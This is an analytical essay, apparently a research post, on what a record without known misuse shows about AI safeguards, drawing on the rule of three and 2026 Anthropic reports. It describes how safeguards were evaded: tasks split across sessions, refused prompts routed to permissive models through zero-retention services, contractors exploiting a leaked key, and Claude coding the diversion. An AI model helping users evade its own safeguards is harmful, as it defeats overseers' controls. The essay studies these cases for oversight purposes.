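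These figures show whether developers tended to weaken or strengthen existing commitments, but not whether the frameworks became weaker overall. The developers also added 173 commitments, and the count gives trivial and serious weakenings equal weight. Language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Zhu also doesn't infer a motive, since the people who write a changelog may just be more enthusiastic about what they added. Still, an auditor who reads only the current version will treat every unannounced change as part of the baseline, so small changes escape notice.

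Drift can also spread between companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Once a rival's model offers the same help, the threshold no longer applies to Meta's. Some researchers fear that such clauses will let the whole industry weaken its standards together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, responds that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards.

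### What a ratchet costs

Regulatory ratchets accumulate useless rules because an accident creates pressure to add a rule, and nothing creates similar pressure to remove an old one. Some of the conditions for this exist in AI, since rules based on past failures can be broad enough to block a good deal of harmless work. The record so far is mixed. According to Zhu, when companies revised their existing promises, they mostly loosened them, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless protein-design tasks as the model before it. A ratchet on filters would therefore correct for a different error than a ratchet on written commitments.

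One remedy for the accumulation of rules is a sunset clause, under which a rule expires on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. By the break-even rule, this suits safeguards against moderate harms, where letting a useful rule lapse by oversight does about as much harm as keeping a useless one. It suits safeguards against severe harms badly, because an oversight could do a thousand times more harm than keeping the rule for another year. For severe harms, a compulsory review that leaves the safeguard in force until the review is finished would catch many of the same useless rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already has a similar requirement. Zhu reports that companies that sign it must reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year and explain how and why they changed them.

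A ratchet can also discourage developers from adopting safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" original had he known that people would treat any retreat as dishonourable. He also describes enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities that would trigger its strictest requirements, because crossing that line could have forced the company to pause. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund describe the same incentive. A ratchet damages the evidence it was meant to protect if strict consequences distort the measurements.

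*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses this point to support the opposite arrangement. It considers devices that would enforce agreed rules on AI chips themselves, and suggests that the rules might be allowed to change only by becoming more permissive. Governments could then accept very strict rules after a major incident without fearing that somebody would later use the system to tighten control further.

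Defenders of a ratchet can cite Karnofsky's own account. He believes the old policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He also recalls that when colleagues wanted to change a filter or exempt a customer, someone would often object that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. This made such changes harder without prohibiting them, and Karnofsky thinks it worked well.

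He wants future revisions to involve some friction too, but less than this one, which took a year. He disagrees with the critics mostly about the starting presumption. He would judge every change on its merits, so that a bad policy is easy to fix and a good one is hard to change for bad reasons. But outsiders often can't see the reasons for a change. They can use a presumption against loosening instead, though they need it less as a company publishes more evidence.

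The most serious objection is that delay can lead to deaths. If a filter slows work on vaccines or stops a hospital from securing its computers, people may die, and their deaths are as irreversible as any harm the filter prevents. The break-even rule can account for these deaths by including them in C, the losses from keeping the safeguard. If they make C a hundred times larger than the developer had assumed, a harm that seemed a thousand times as large as C is only ten times as large. Break-even then rises from 0.001 to 0.1, and three clean years are enough instead of seventeen. A developer that counts only its own lost sales will keep some safeguards far too long.

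Waiting is also less valuable when it does harm. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but the damage from warming during a delay may also be irreversible. It adds that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce the ignorance that prompted it. A developer that keeps a filter "until we know more" but funds no work to find out bears the filter's drawbacks every year and ends up with no better grounds for a decision.

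## How much a record without known misuse can show

The worked examples so far assumed that a dangerous model has a 0.30 chance of showing misuse in a given year, but nobody has measured that chance for a real model. Medical statisticians have a simple method that doesn't require this number, for cases where a feared complication has not yet happened.

### The rule of three

Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the method in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell that paper's main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction. The problem is to estimate how risky the new agent could still be.

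Let p be the chance of a reaction in one patient. If the patients are independent of each other, the chance that n of them in a row have no reaction is (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a long clean run very unlikely. The usual convention is to find the p at which the chance of a clean run has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

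p ≈ 3/n.

If no adverse events occur among n patients, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n. For 167 patients it is 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so the new agent could still be much riskier. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or complications. The paper advises using the rule only when n is above 30.

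The same rule works for time. If events happen independently and at a steady average rate, T years without one give an upper bound of 3/T events a year. Three years without an event therefore rule out only rates above about one a year, because a harm that occurs once a year on average would still not occur for three years in a row 5% of the time. To show that the rate is below one event in a thousand years, a developer would need about 3,000 years of comparable exposure without an event.

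The developer in the earlier example needed only seventeen clean years to bring its estimate below 0.001 because that example allowed just two kinds of model, and the dangerous kind showed misuse in 30% of years. Seventeen clean years were nearly enough to exclude it. A model that causes a catastrophe once in 200 years on average fits neither kind. It has a 92% chance of getting through seventeen years without one, so a clean record of that length is little evidence against such a rare danger.

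### Rare failures in software and cars

Engineers met this problem long before AI developers did. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flying hours, and by the 1990s software controlled some of the systems concerned. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing could show that a program was that reliable. They took an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees the program run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that it runs for at least another t hours is

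t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. An observer would have to watch a program run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without a failure to have even odds that it will run for another billion without one. By the same formula, three years of a model's deployment without an incident would leave a one in four chance of an incident in the fourth.

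*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the calculation for driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years. If some deaths occur and the company wants to estimate the rate to within 20%, it needs about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

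Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 without a death. By the rule of three, this record ruled out only death rates more than about 200 times that of human drivers. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles. By the same rule, about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers, and a hundred cars could drive that far in about two months.

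Kinds of AI misuse also differ in how often they would occur. If a model made spam or phishing much easier, a developer with good monitoring could expect to see many cases within months, so finding none would be some evidence that it didn't. The harms in OpenAI's severe risk categories would be rare even if the model were dangerous, so a clean record shows least about the safeguards with the highest stakes.

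### Knowledge from outside the record

People trust aircraft for reasons other than a billion hours of observation. Winkler and colleagues object to the rule of three because it ignores everything except the run of clean trials. Before seeing any patients, a radiologist might expect the new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one and be 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky. Combining that belief with the 167 clean cases lowers the upper bound from 1.8% to 0.11% and gives an average estimate of 0.022%.

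For AI, prior knowledge could include how few groups have ever tried to make biological weapons, or how often novices fail at the laboratory work. A developer may rely on this knowledge but should say so, so that people can dispute it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers who claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only a thousand must have believed in that figure before the test. The test adds almost nothing to their confidence, and a developer in that position shouldn't present its clean record as the reason for its confidence.

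The upper bound also isn't a best estimate. Winkler and colleagues illustrate this with the real case of one of their newborn daughters, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-alarm rate, and 5.3% using the average estimate. The higher false-alarm rate made a real illness look less likely, so using it was not the cautious choice.

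The break-even rule likewise requires the average estimate of p. A developer that uses 3/n instead will overstate the expected harm and may keep a safeguard whose drawbacks outweigh the harm it prevents. A critic who points out that a rate of one a year can't be excluded has not shown that this rate is likely.

### What to count

Counting something more numerous lowers the bound on the risk per unit, but not the bound on the number of attacks in another year of the same size. Suppose people have a billion conversations with a model in a year, and no biological attack follows. The bound on the risk per conversation is only three in a billion. If people have another billion conversations next year, the bound on the number of attacks is a billion times that, which is three. The result is the same if the developer counts words or users instead.

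Nearly all of those conversations were also irrelevant, because the only trials that matter are attempts by people who wanted to cause the harm and could have caused it with the model's help. If forty such people tried in a year and none succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/40, or 7.5%. If only two tried, we could infer almost nothing from their failure about how the next two will do.

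If only two people a year attempt an attack, the yearly risk may be low however useful the model is. A developer can then reasonably say that it doesn't matter why there were no attacks, but only as long as the number of attempts stays low. Loosening a safeguard can itself raise that number, because people who gave up on a model that refused them may return when they hear that it no longer does. Testing supports a forecast only if the tests resemble the later use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program that is reliable for one group of users may fail often for another, and that engineers have no good way to predict its reliability for the second group from its record with the first.

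The trials must also be independent. A researcher who sends a thousand messages about one project has made one attempt. A group that uses the same plan and laboratory ten times may fail each time because of one mistake about how to grow a virus, which is little evidence that a group that doesn't make the mistake would fail too. Developers therefore have far fewer useful trials than their usage figures suggest, and they usually don't know how many they have.

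### Misuse that nobody notices

The calculation so far has assumed that a developer would know about every case of misuse. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads a claim such as "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part, and for how long.

Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the developer finds out about a case if one occurs. The chance that a trial produces a known case is then p × d, and the chance of n trials without a known case is (1 − pd)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving as before gives

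p ≈ 3/(nd).

Suppose 300 people have tried to get serious help from a model toward a weapon, and the developer knows of nobody who got that help.

| Detection probability d | Upper bound on the share who got serious help | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 30 |
| 0.01 | 100% (no information) | 300 |

The last column is 3/d, which a developer can calculate without knowing how many people tried. If the developer would notice one case in ten, about thirty cases could have happened without it noticing any.

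An average d can hide a group whose misuse would rarely be detected. If half of the 300 are careless, with a detection probability of 0.9, and half are careful, with a detection probability of 0.01, the average is about 0.46, which gives a bound near 2%. But for the careful half alone, nd is only 1.5, so the record can't rule out any rate of misuse among them. The careful people are probably also the ones who could do the most damage.

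Several things can lower d. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations, so investigators can't review them later. Once a developer has published a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, it has no traffic to inspect.

Much harm also happens outside the developer's systems. A fraudster may ask for an ordinary business letter and send it to a victim, and a chemist may read an answer and then spend months in a laboratory. The police or a hospital may learn of the harm without anyone connecting it to a model. Harm may also be missing from the record because it has not yet come to light. If a kind of harm takes two years to discover, only the first year of a three-year record is useful for judging it, and the most recent model may have no useful record yet.

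People also disguise their requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group split the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. A Russian buyer of restricted goods made requests that each looked mundane, such as asking for price quotes or looking up suppliers. In both cases the evidence of misuse lay in the pattern of requests, which a classifier that judges one message at a time could easily miss.

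According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance says drug companies should not estimate how common a side effect is from reports that doctors and patients submit voluntarily. If a side effect did not appear in the trials, they should apply the rule of three to the number of trial patients, which can overstate how common it is. Public databases of AI incidents resemble the voluntary reports. They can show that a kind of misuse exists, but the lack of any record of it is weak evidence that it doesn't.

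A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010; "anthropic" here refers to observers, not the company) argues that survivors therefore underestimate such risks. Suppose a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening in some past period, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. Only about 9% of the histories that still contain people would include the catastrophe, so people who judged by their own past would put the risk 5.5 times too low. If nobody could have survived, they should have "no confidence" in an estimate based on history. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) replies that long survival is itself evidence that such catastrophes are rare, and that this cancels the bias. Someone who sees a coin land tails a thousand times should think heads unlikely, even if a single head would have killed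 them. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* reaches a similar result for nuclear war, while *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the original argument. Thomas's reply seems stronger, but it only lets us treat survival as ordinary evidence, and three years without extinction rule out only rates above about one extinction a year.

### Estimating the detection probability

A developer can measure part of d by planting test cases. It might ask biologists to pose as misusers on ordinary accounts, without telling its investigators which accounts those are. If the investigators find 45 of 60 planted cases, d is about 0.75 for cases of that kind. If they find all 30 in a test of 30, they may still be missing up to 10% of such cases, by the rule of three.

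The accuracy of the result depends on how well the testers disguise what they are doing. Testers who log in from the office and ask directly for a dangerous recipe will make d look higher than it is. The test would be more realistic if they bought access through a reseller, spread the work over several accounts and described it as vaccine research. Even then, the exercise measures only whether the developer notices suspicious use of its own service, not whether anyone would trace an attack back to the model afterwards.

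Another method compares two detectors that work in different ways. Suppose a classifier finds 40 real cases of misuse, human investigators who haven't seen its results find 30, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The classifier found 12 of the investigators' 30, so its detection probability is about 0.4. If it found 40 cases at that rate, there were about 100 in all. Together, the two found 58, so both missed about 42. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

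The estimate relies on the two detectors being independent, and Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to doubt that they will be. Some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one version would be right when another failed. In experiments, this helped much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Some misuse is probably hard for every detector to find, too. If another 100 cases were so well disguised that neither the classifier nor the investigators could find them, both lists would look the same. The estimate would still be 100 cases, but the true number would be 200, and the combined detection probability would be 0.29 instead of 0.58.

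Comparing lists has a further drawback when the record is clean. If neither detector has found a case, there is no overlap to measure, so the developer has to try the method on a milder or more common kind of misuse and assume that serious misuse is about as easy to find. But people planning serious harm have more reason to hide, so the true d is likely to be lower. Planted cases don't have this problem, so a developer with an empty record should probably start with them.

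### The biological cases of September 2026

Until September 2026, the public record of biological misuse of commercial AI models was close to empty. Anthropic wrote in its report that, as far as it knew, no private company had ever published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for developing biological weapons. It then described five cases from its own platform and dated the discovery or ban in four of them to May 2026.

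One case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months, to spread more easily and escape the immune system. The application listed civilian researchers, but they were to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and hid the contents by using a service with zero data retention. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model.

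In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The data suggested that the researcher's group probably had the virus itself. Anthropic's classifiers block this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest ones. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical.

A third account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The classifier allowed this because the project aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

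The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims, in state-supported programmes. One built a collection of venom molecules and a system for optimising them that could produce painkillers or paralysing agents. The other redesigned toxins on a computer and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude, telling it to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague. Anthropic gives no starting date, but the researcher wrote more than one quarterly report, which implies at least several months of work. In both cases Anthropic's classifier allowed most requests, as designed. It is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were experts studying new molecules.

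None of this proves that anyone attempted an attack. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists, doesn't assert that any of them meant harm, and says the cases aren't evidence of an imminent threat. It has some interest in how the cases look, because it uses them to argue for keeping logs and for restricting advanced biology to vetted users. Outsiders can't check much because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

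How much the cases undermine the earlier record depends on what readers had concluded from it. The cases give no reason to revise the conclusion that nobody had carried out a biological attack with Claude's help. But a reader in August 2026 would have been wrong to conclude that virologists at military institutes weren't seeking Claude's help, or that the public would soon hear if they were, since Anthropic had by then known of the cases for about three months. Even a reader inside Anthropic in April, with full access to its list of known cases, might have made the same mistake about a project that was already producing quarterly reports.

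How Anthropic found the cases also bears on d. The chikungunya investigation started with a blocked request. A developer that stopped blocking requests because it had seen no misuse would also lose one way of detecting misuse, unless it kept the classifier running to flag requests. In the toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions. It would have had less reason to investigate a researcher doing the same work under a real name in a permitted country.

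Bans didn't end the chikungunya case either. The platform's operator was back within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that kept no data. The operator routed biology questions to permissive models more thoroughly and added a test that failed if a prompt of the kind Claude rejects reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the operator had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic would no longer see the diverted questions, so its record would have become cleaner while the research continued. Later papers from the project described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

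Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had both peaceful and military uses. The search suggests that n is roughly dozens of projects a month at most for this group, far smaller than the number of conversations Claude has in that time. The search could also have been used to estimate d if Anthropic had reported how many of the worrying projects its routine monitoring had already flagged.

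## Whether the safeguards themselves produced the clean record

To decide whether to loosen a safeguard, a developer needs to know how people would behave without it, and a clean record may contain very little information about that. Even if the developer could detect every case of misuse and found none, it would have observed only how people behave with its safeguards in place.

### Ginsburg's umbrella

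A well-known statement of this problem comes from American voting law. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required places with a history of discrimination to get federal permission, called preclearance, before changing their voting rules. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that selected those places. According to the National Constitution Center's *Shelby County v. Holder*, the majority held that Congress had to justify such requirements by current needs. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2013), dissenting in *Shelby County v. Holder*, answered that current conditions included preclearance itself. She wrote that ending it while it was still stopping discriminatory changes was like "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet."

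A person holding an umbrella may be dry because it isn't raining or because the umbrella works. They can find out which by checking the umbrella for water. Ginsburg had similar evidence. Over 22 years, the Justice Department dealt with more than 1,500 discriminatory practices in the covered places, or more than one a week according to Reed College's *Ginsburg, Dissenting*. She could also quote the majority's own statement that voting discrimination still existed.

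Ginsburg's umbrella comparison doesn't show that every safeguard is needed. A developer that credited each clean year to its safeguards, and treated each incident as a reason to add more, could never loosen anything. Her argument undercuts a clean record as a reason for dropping a safeguard, but the case for keeping it still requires evidence about the risk it guards against.

Safeguards can greatly reduce how much a clean record lowers the estimated risk. In the earlier example, a clean year lowered the estimated probability that a model was dangerous from 0.20 to 0.15, because a dangerous model had a 0.30 chance of showing misuse and any other model had a 0.02 chance of a false alarm. If a filter cuts the dangerous model's chance of showing misuse to 0.03 and the chance of a false alarm stays at 0.02, a clean year lowers the estimate only to 0.198 (0.194 out of 0.978).

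The same thing happens to an upper bound. Let r be the number of serious cases a year without the safeguard, and let e again be the fraction that the safeguard prevents. The record then measures

r × (1 − e),

and the developer has to divide by (1 − e) to learn anything about r. By the rule of three, three clean years with perfect detection put the rate under the safeguard below about one case a year. If the safeguard stops 90% of cases, the rate without it could still be ten a year. If it stops 99%, the rate could be a hundred.

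The more effective a filter is, the less evidence its clean record provides about what would happen without it. A developer can't consistently claim that its filter stops nearly everything and also cite the lack of incidents as proof that the filter is unnecessary. If the filter stops almost nothing, the record does describe the unprotected model fairly well, but the filter's ineffectiveness is then a simpler reason to remove it.

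For an AI developer, the comparable evidence is the requests that its safeguards block. These are harder to interpret than the Justice Department's files. Many are false positives, so someone has to review them before counting them as attempts, and informed people may still disagree about them. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's September report before its release and called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic itself didn't assert that any of the researchers meant harm.

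Safeguards also prevent some misuse attempts from being made at all, because people who expect a refusal don't ask. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic wrote that, with one exception, the misuse cases did not involve its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Misusers may have had no interest in those models, or the stricter safeguards may have kept them away. The models were also newer, and Anthropic restricted access to some of them. The bird flu researcher in that report turned to the weakest Claude models because the classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones, so the safeguards explain at least part of the pattern.

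### Eleven months without a filter

The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to find a period when people used a model without the safeguard. Anthropic accidentally created one such period and disclosed it in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

In May 2025 Anthropic began running classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 they did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and that they produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for. The setting that stopped the classifiers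 from blocking also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, so Anthropic later had to search the transcripts.

Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message the contractors had sent and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who worked on the same platforms, produced 757 of these. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Excluding both groups left 62 transcripts.

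Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations touched on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. It reasoned in part that serious help toward a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks, and most of these were short (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

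This is better evidence than an ordinary clean record because the filter can't have caused it. How much better depends on how likely the review is to detect dangerous biology. The red-teamers' transcripts can be used to estimate this because they serve as planted test cases. If Anthropic knows how many of them contained dangerous biology, it can calculate what share Sonnet 5 flagged. If the red-teamers didn't disguise their requests, that share would overstate how well the review detects disguised misuse.

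The review also had two likely blind spots. Flagging individual transcripts can miss a project that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces, as the rocket engineers in Yemen did. The average contractor took part in about 2,700 exchanges, more than enough to split up a project this way even if each conversation was short. Misuse by a red-teamer would also look like assigned work. Even with 30 of the 378 transcripts found clean, about one in ten of the others could still be concerning.

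### Why Anthropic raised its estimate

In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic had published a risk report that rated the danger from its models as very low. In August it changed that past rating to low. (It also raised its current rating for harm from misaligned models from very low to low, but for a different reason, a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

Anthropic found no misuse, yet concluded that the risk had been higher than it thought. The lack of misuse was mildly reassuring about the contractors, but the safeguards had failed to cover a large group of people for eleven months without anyone noticing, which was a bad sign about the safeguards. According to The Next Web, the February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to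 us."

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks this is the right thing to worry about. If somebody claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had bypassed them entirely rather than found a jailbreak. This possibility affects how a developer should estimate e. If a filter stops 95% of the dangerous requests it examines, but 10% of dangerous requests take a route where it doesn't run, it stops only 85.5% of them overall, even if it stops 95% in tests.

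This result is mixed for someone who wants to loosen safeguards. A low e means that the filter contributed less to the earlier clean record than people assumed, so the record is somewhat more reassuring about the model. It also means that some of the protection they relied on did not exist. Anthropic said it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable. Developers who do look may find other accidental tests of what happens without a filter.

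### Why contractors cannot stand in for the public

Even if the review missed nothing, 50,000 people is a small sample for such rare behaviour. Finding no misusers among them gives an upper bound of six in 100,000 on the share of users who are misusers. If the true share were one in 100,000, a group of 50,000 would have a 61% chance of containing none, while a service with 100 million users would have about a thousand.

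The contractors also differed from the public in ways that matter more than their number. They were doing assigned work and had every reason to think that someone would read what they wrote. A person planning an attack would normally choose a less supervised place to ask, and several of the people in Anthropic's September cases had made some effort to find one.

Nobody had announced that the filters were off, either, so a contractor who wanted help with a weapon would have expected to be blocked and might never have tried. The gap therefore tested what happens when a filter stops blocking but people still think it works. If the filters were loosened publicly, people would know they had changed, and this could attract those who had given up or gone elsewhere.

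However, the workers were not carefully screened. Anthropic wrote that a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026. The group's good behaviour is therefore stronger evidence than that of vetted biologists would be. The result could reasonably support lighter filtering for a similar workforce whose employer knows who they are. It offers much less support for dropping the filter on a service open to anyone with an email address.

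A smaller incident on the same platforms involved people willing to break rules. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. The group was too small to show much about misuse, but Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip after it had been open for several weeks, which suggests its own detection was weak at the time.

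### Open models without safeguards

Open-weight models provide a second comparison. Anyone can download the weights and run the model without the developer's filters, and people also publish "abliterated" versions, altered so that they no longer refuse requests. If safeguards prevent a lot of misuse, people should be misusing these models more than safeguarded ones.

It is hard to find out whether safeguards produced the clean record, because most published figures measure what a model will answer. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a test by Scale, a company that sells AI testing and training data. On 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks, the leading open-weight model broke the rules 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%. These figures show that safeguards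 change what models produce, but not how many attacks followed or how many attackers would have succeeded without a model.

Safeguards may explain the clean record of a closed model but not of an open one, whose record could look clean because no developer sees the conversations and misuse is unlikely to be detected. Comparing companies is more informative for harms that are common and visible, such as the sexualised images of real people that users made with xAI's Grok. For biological weapons, The New York Times wrote in September 2026 that past examples of misuse had generally come from research settings. A mass-casualty attack would be hard to miss, so the lack of one is some evidence that open models have not yet made such attacks frequent. It can't rule out a rate of one every few years, and it is weak evidence about closed models that are more capable.

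Open models also support a broader argument for loosening that doesn't depend on a clean record. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an engineer's angry version of it. Claude had found a security flaw in the engineer's own product that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Applying for an exemption meant waiting several business days, showing an identity document and giving up any special data retention terms. techtipsy points out that criminals don't have to apply, because they use open models without safeguards. On this view, a filter on Claude burdens honest people without reducing the number of attacks.

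The argument correctly counts only the extra harm a safeguard prevents once people have switched to the next best tool, but it is wrong if it assumes that tool is always equally good. ai.rud.is describes the open model GLM 5.3 as equal in capability to Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity model, but only as an opinion. Suppose an open model gives attackers 80% of the help that a closed one would. The filter on the closed model can then prevent at most a fifth of the harm. If the harm is a thousand times the cost of the filter, the filter breaks even when the probability of harm is 0.005, so it may well be worth keeping. If the harm is only three times the cost, the filter isn't worth keeping even if the harm is certain.

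Misusers' behavior is also informative. The operator in the chikungunya case sent risky requests to other models, which fits techtipsy's argument, but kept coming back to Claude after bans. People don't usually go to that trouble for a product they can replace with something just as good. But Claude may have been better for the clerical parts of the work while other models were good enough for the biology, in which case the filter prevented less than this effort suggests.

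The argument also has a problem when every company uses it. If two developers offer equally capable models without safeguards, each can truthfully say that adding a filter to its own model would achieve little, even though filters on both might achieve a lot. The argument is therefore stronger as advice to one company than to a government or industry body that could set a rule for all of them.

Safeguards on open models may also become harder to strip away. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) describes an approach that interested Stella Biderman, director of the research group EleutherAI. The developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Removing the model's refusals would not give it that knowledge, though a user could still supply some of it from scientific papers. The approach does nothing about models that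 are already public, and it would be difficult to apply to cyberattacks because a model that can repair software has to understand how software breaks.

### Experiments that isolate one safeguard

Accidents and rival products are poor experiments because too many things differ at once. A developer can learn more by changing one safeguard and leaving the rest alone. This matters because safeguards are layered. Anthropic's May 2025 plan for protecting its strongest models listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, threat intelligence and rapid response. A clean record with all of these in place doesn't show what any one of them contributed, which is what the developer usually wants to know.

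The simplest design is to run a classifier without letting it block requests. It scores each request and records which ones it would have stopped, while users get answers as usual. Investigators can then see whether the users it flagged went on to do anything harmful. The contractor gap would have been such an experiment if the system had kept the flags.

The design is most useful when a developer replaces a broad filter with a narrower one. The developer can let the new filter block requests while the old one runs silently, flagging requests without blocking them. The requests that only the old filter flags are the ones the change lets through, so staff can read them from the first day. When Anthropic narrowed the biology filter on Claude Fable 5, it consulted experts, retrained the classifier and, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, verified that it would still generally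 trigger on harmful content. Those checks concern what the new filter blocks, and running the old one silently would add information about who makes the newly permitted requests and what they do next.

The experiment has an ethical limit, because if the classifier has correctly identified someone working on a weapon, the experiment gives that person the answer. The developer can close a spammer's account the next day with little lost, but it can't take back an answer about a dangerous virus. A safer variant keeps the block in place, has the model draft the answer the user would have received, and asks vetted experts to grade it. This shows what the filter withholds, though not what the user would have done with it, and the developer has to guard the drafts closely. Both versions also require staff to read conversations that users may have thought were private.

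In a staggered rollout, the developer loosens the safeguard for one group of users in January and for another in April, and compares the two groups in the months between. News, holidays and new models affect both groups, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the safeguard. Suppose each group has a million users, and investigators find 40 cases of serious fraud in the loosened group and 25 in the other. The safeguard seems to prevent 15 of 40 cases, which makes e about 0.38. A gap that size could still be due to chance, so the developer would want a longer trial or larger groups. If the harm is so rare that neither group has any cases, the developer learns almost nothing about e.

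The groups in a trial also have to stay separate. A fraudster who hears that one country has looser rules can open an account there, and the trial will exaggerate the effect of loosening. Random assignment of accounts within a country is harder to exploit, as long as people can't easily open several.

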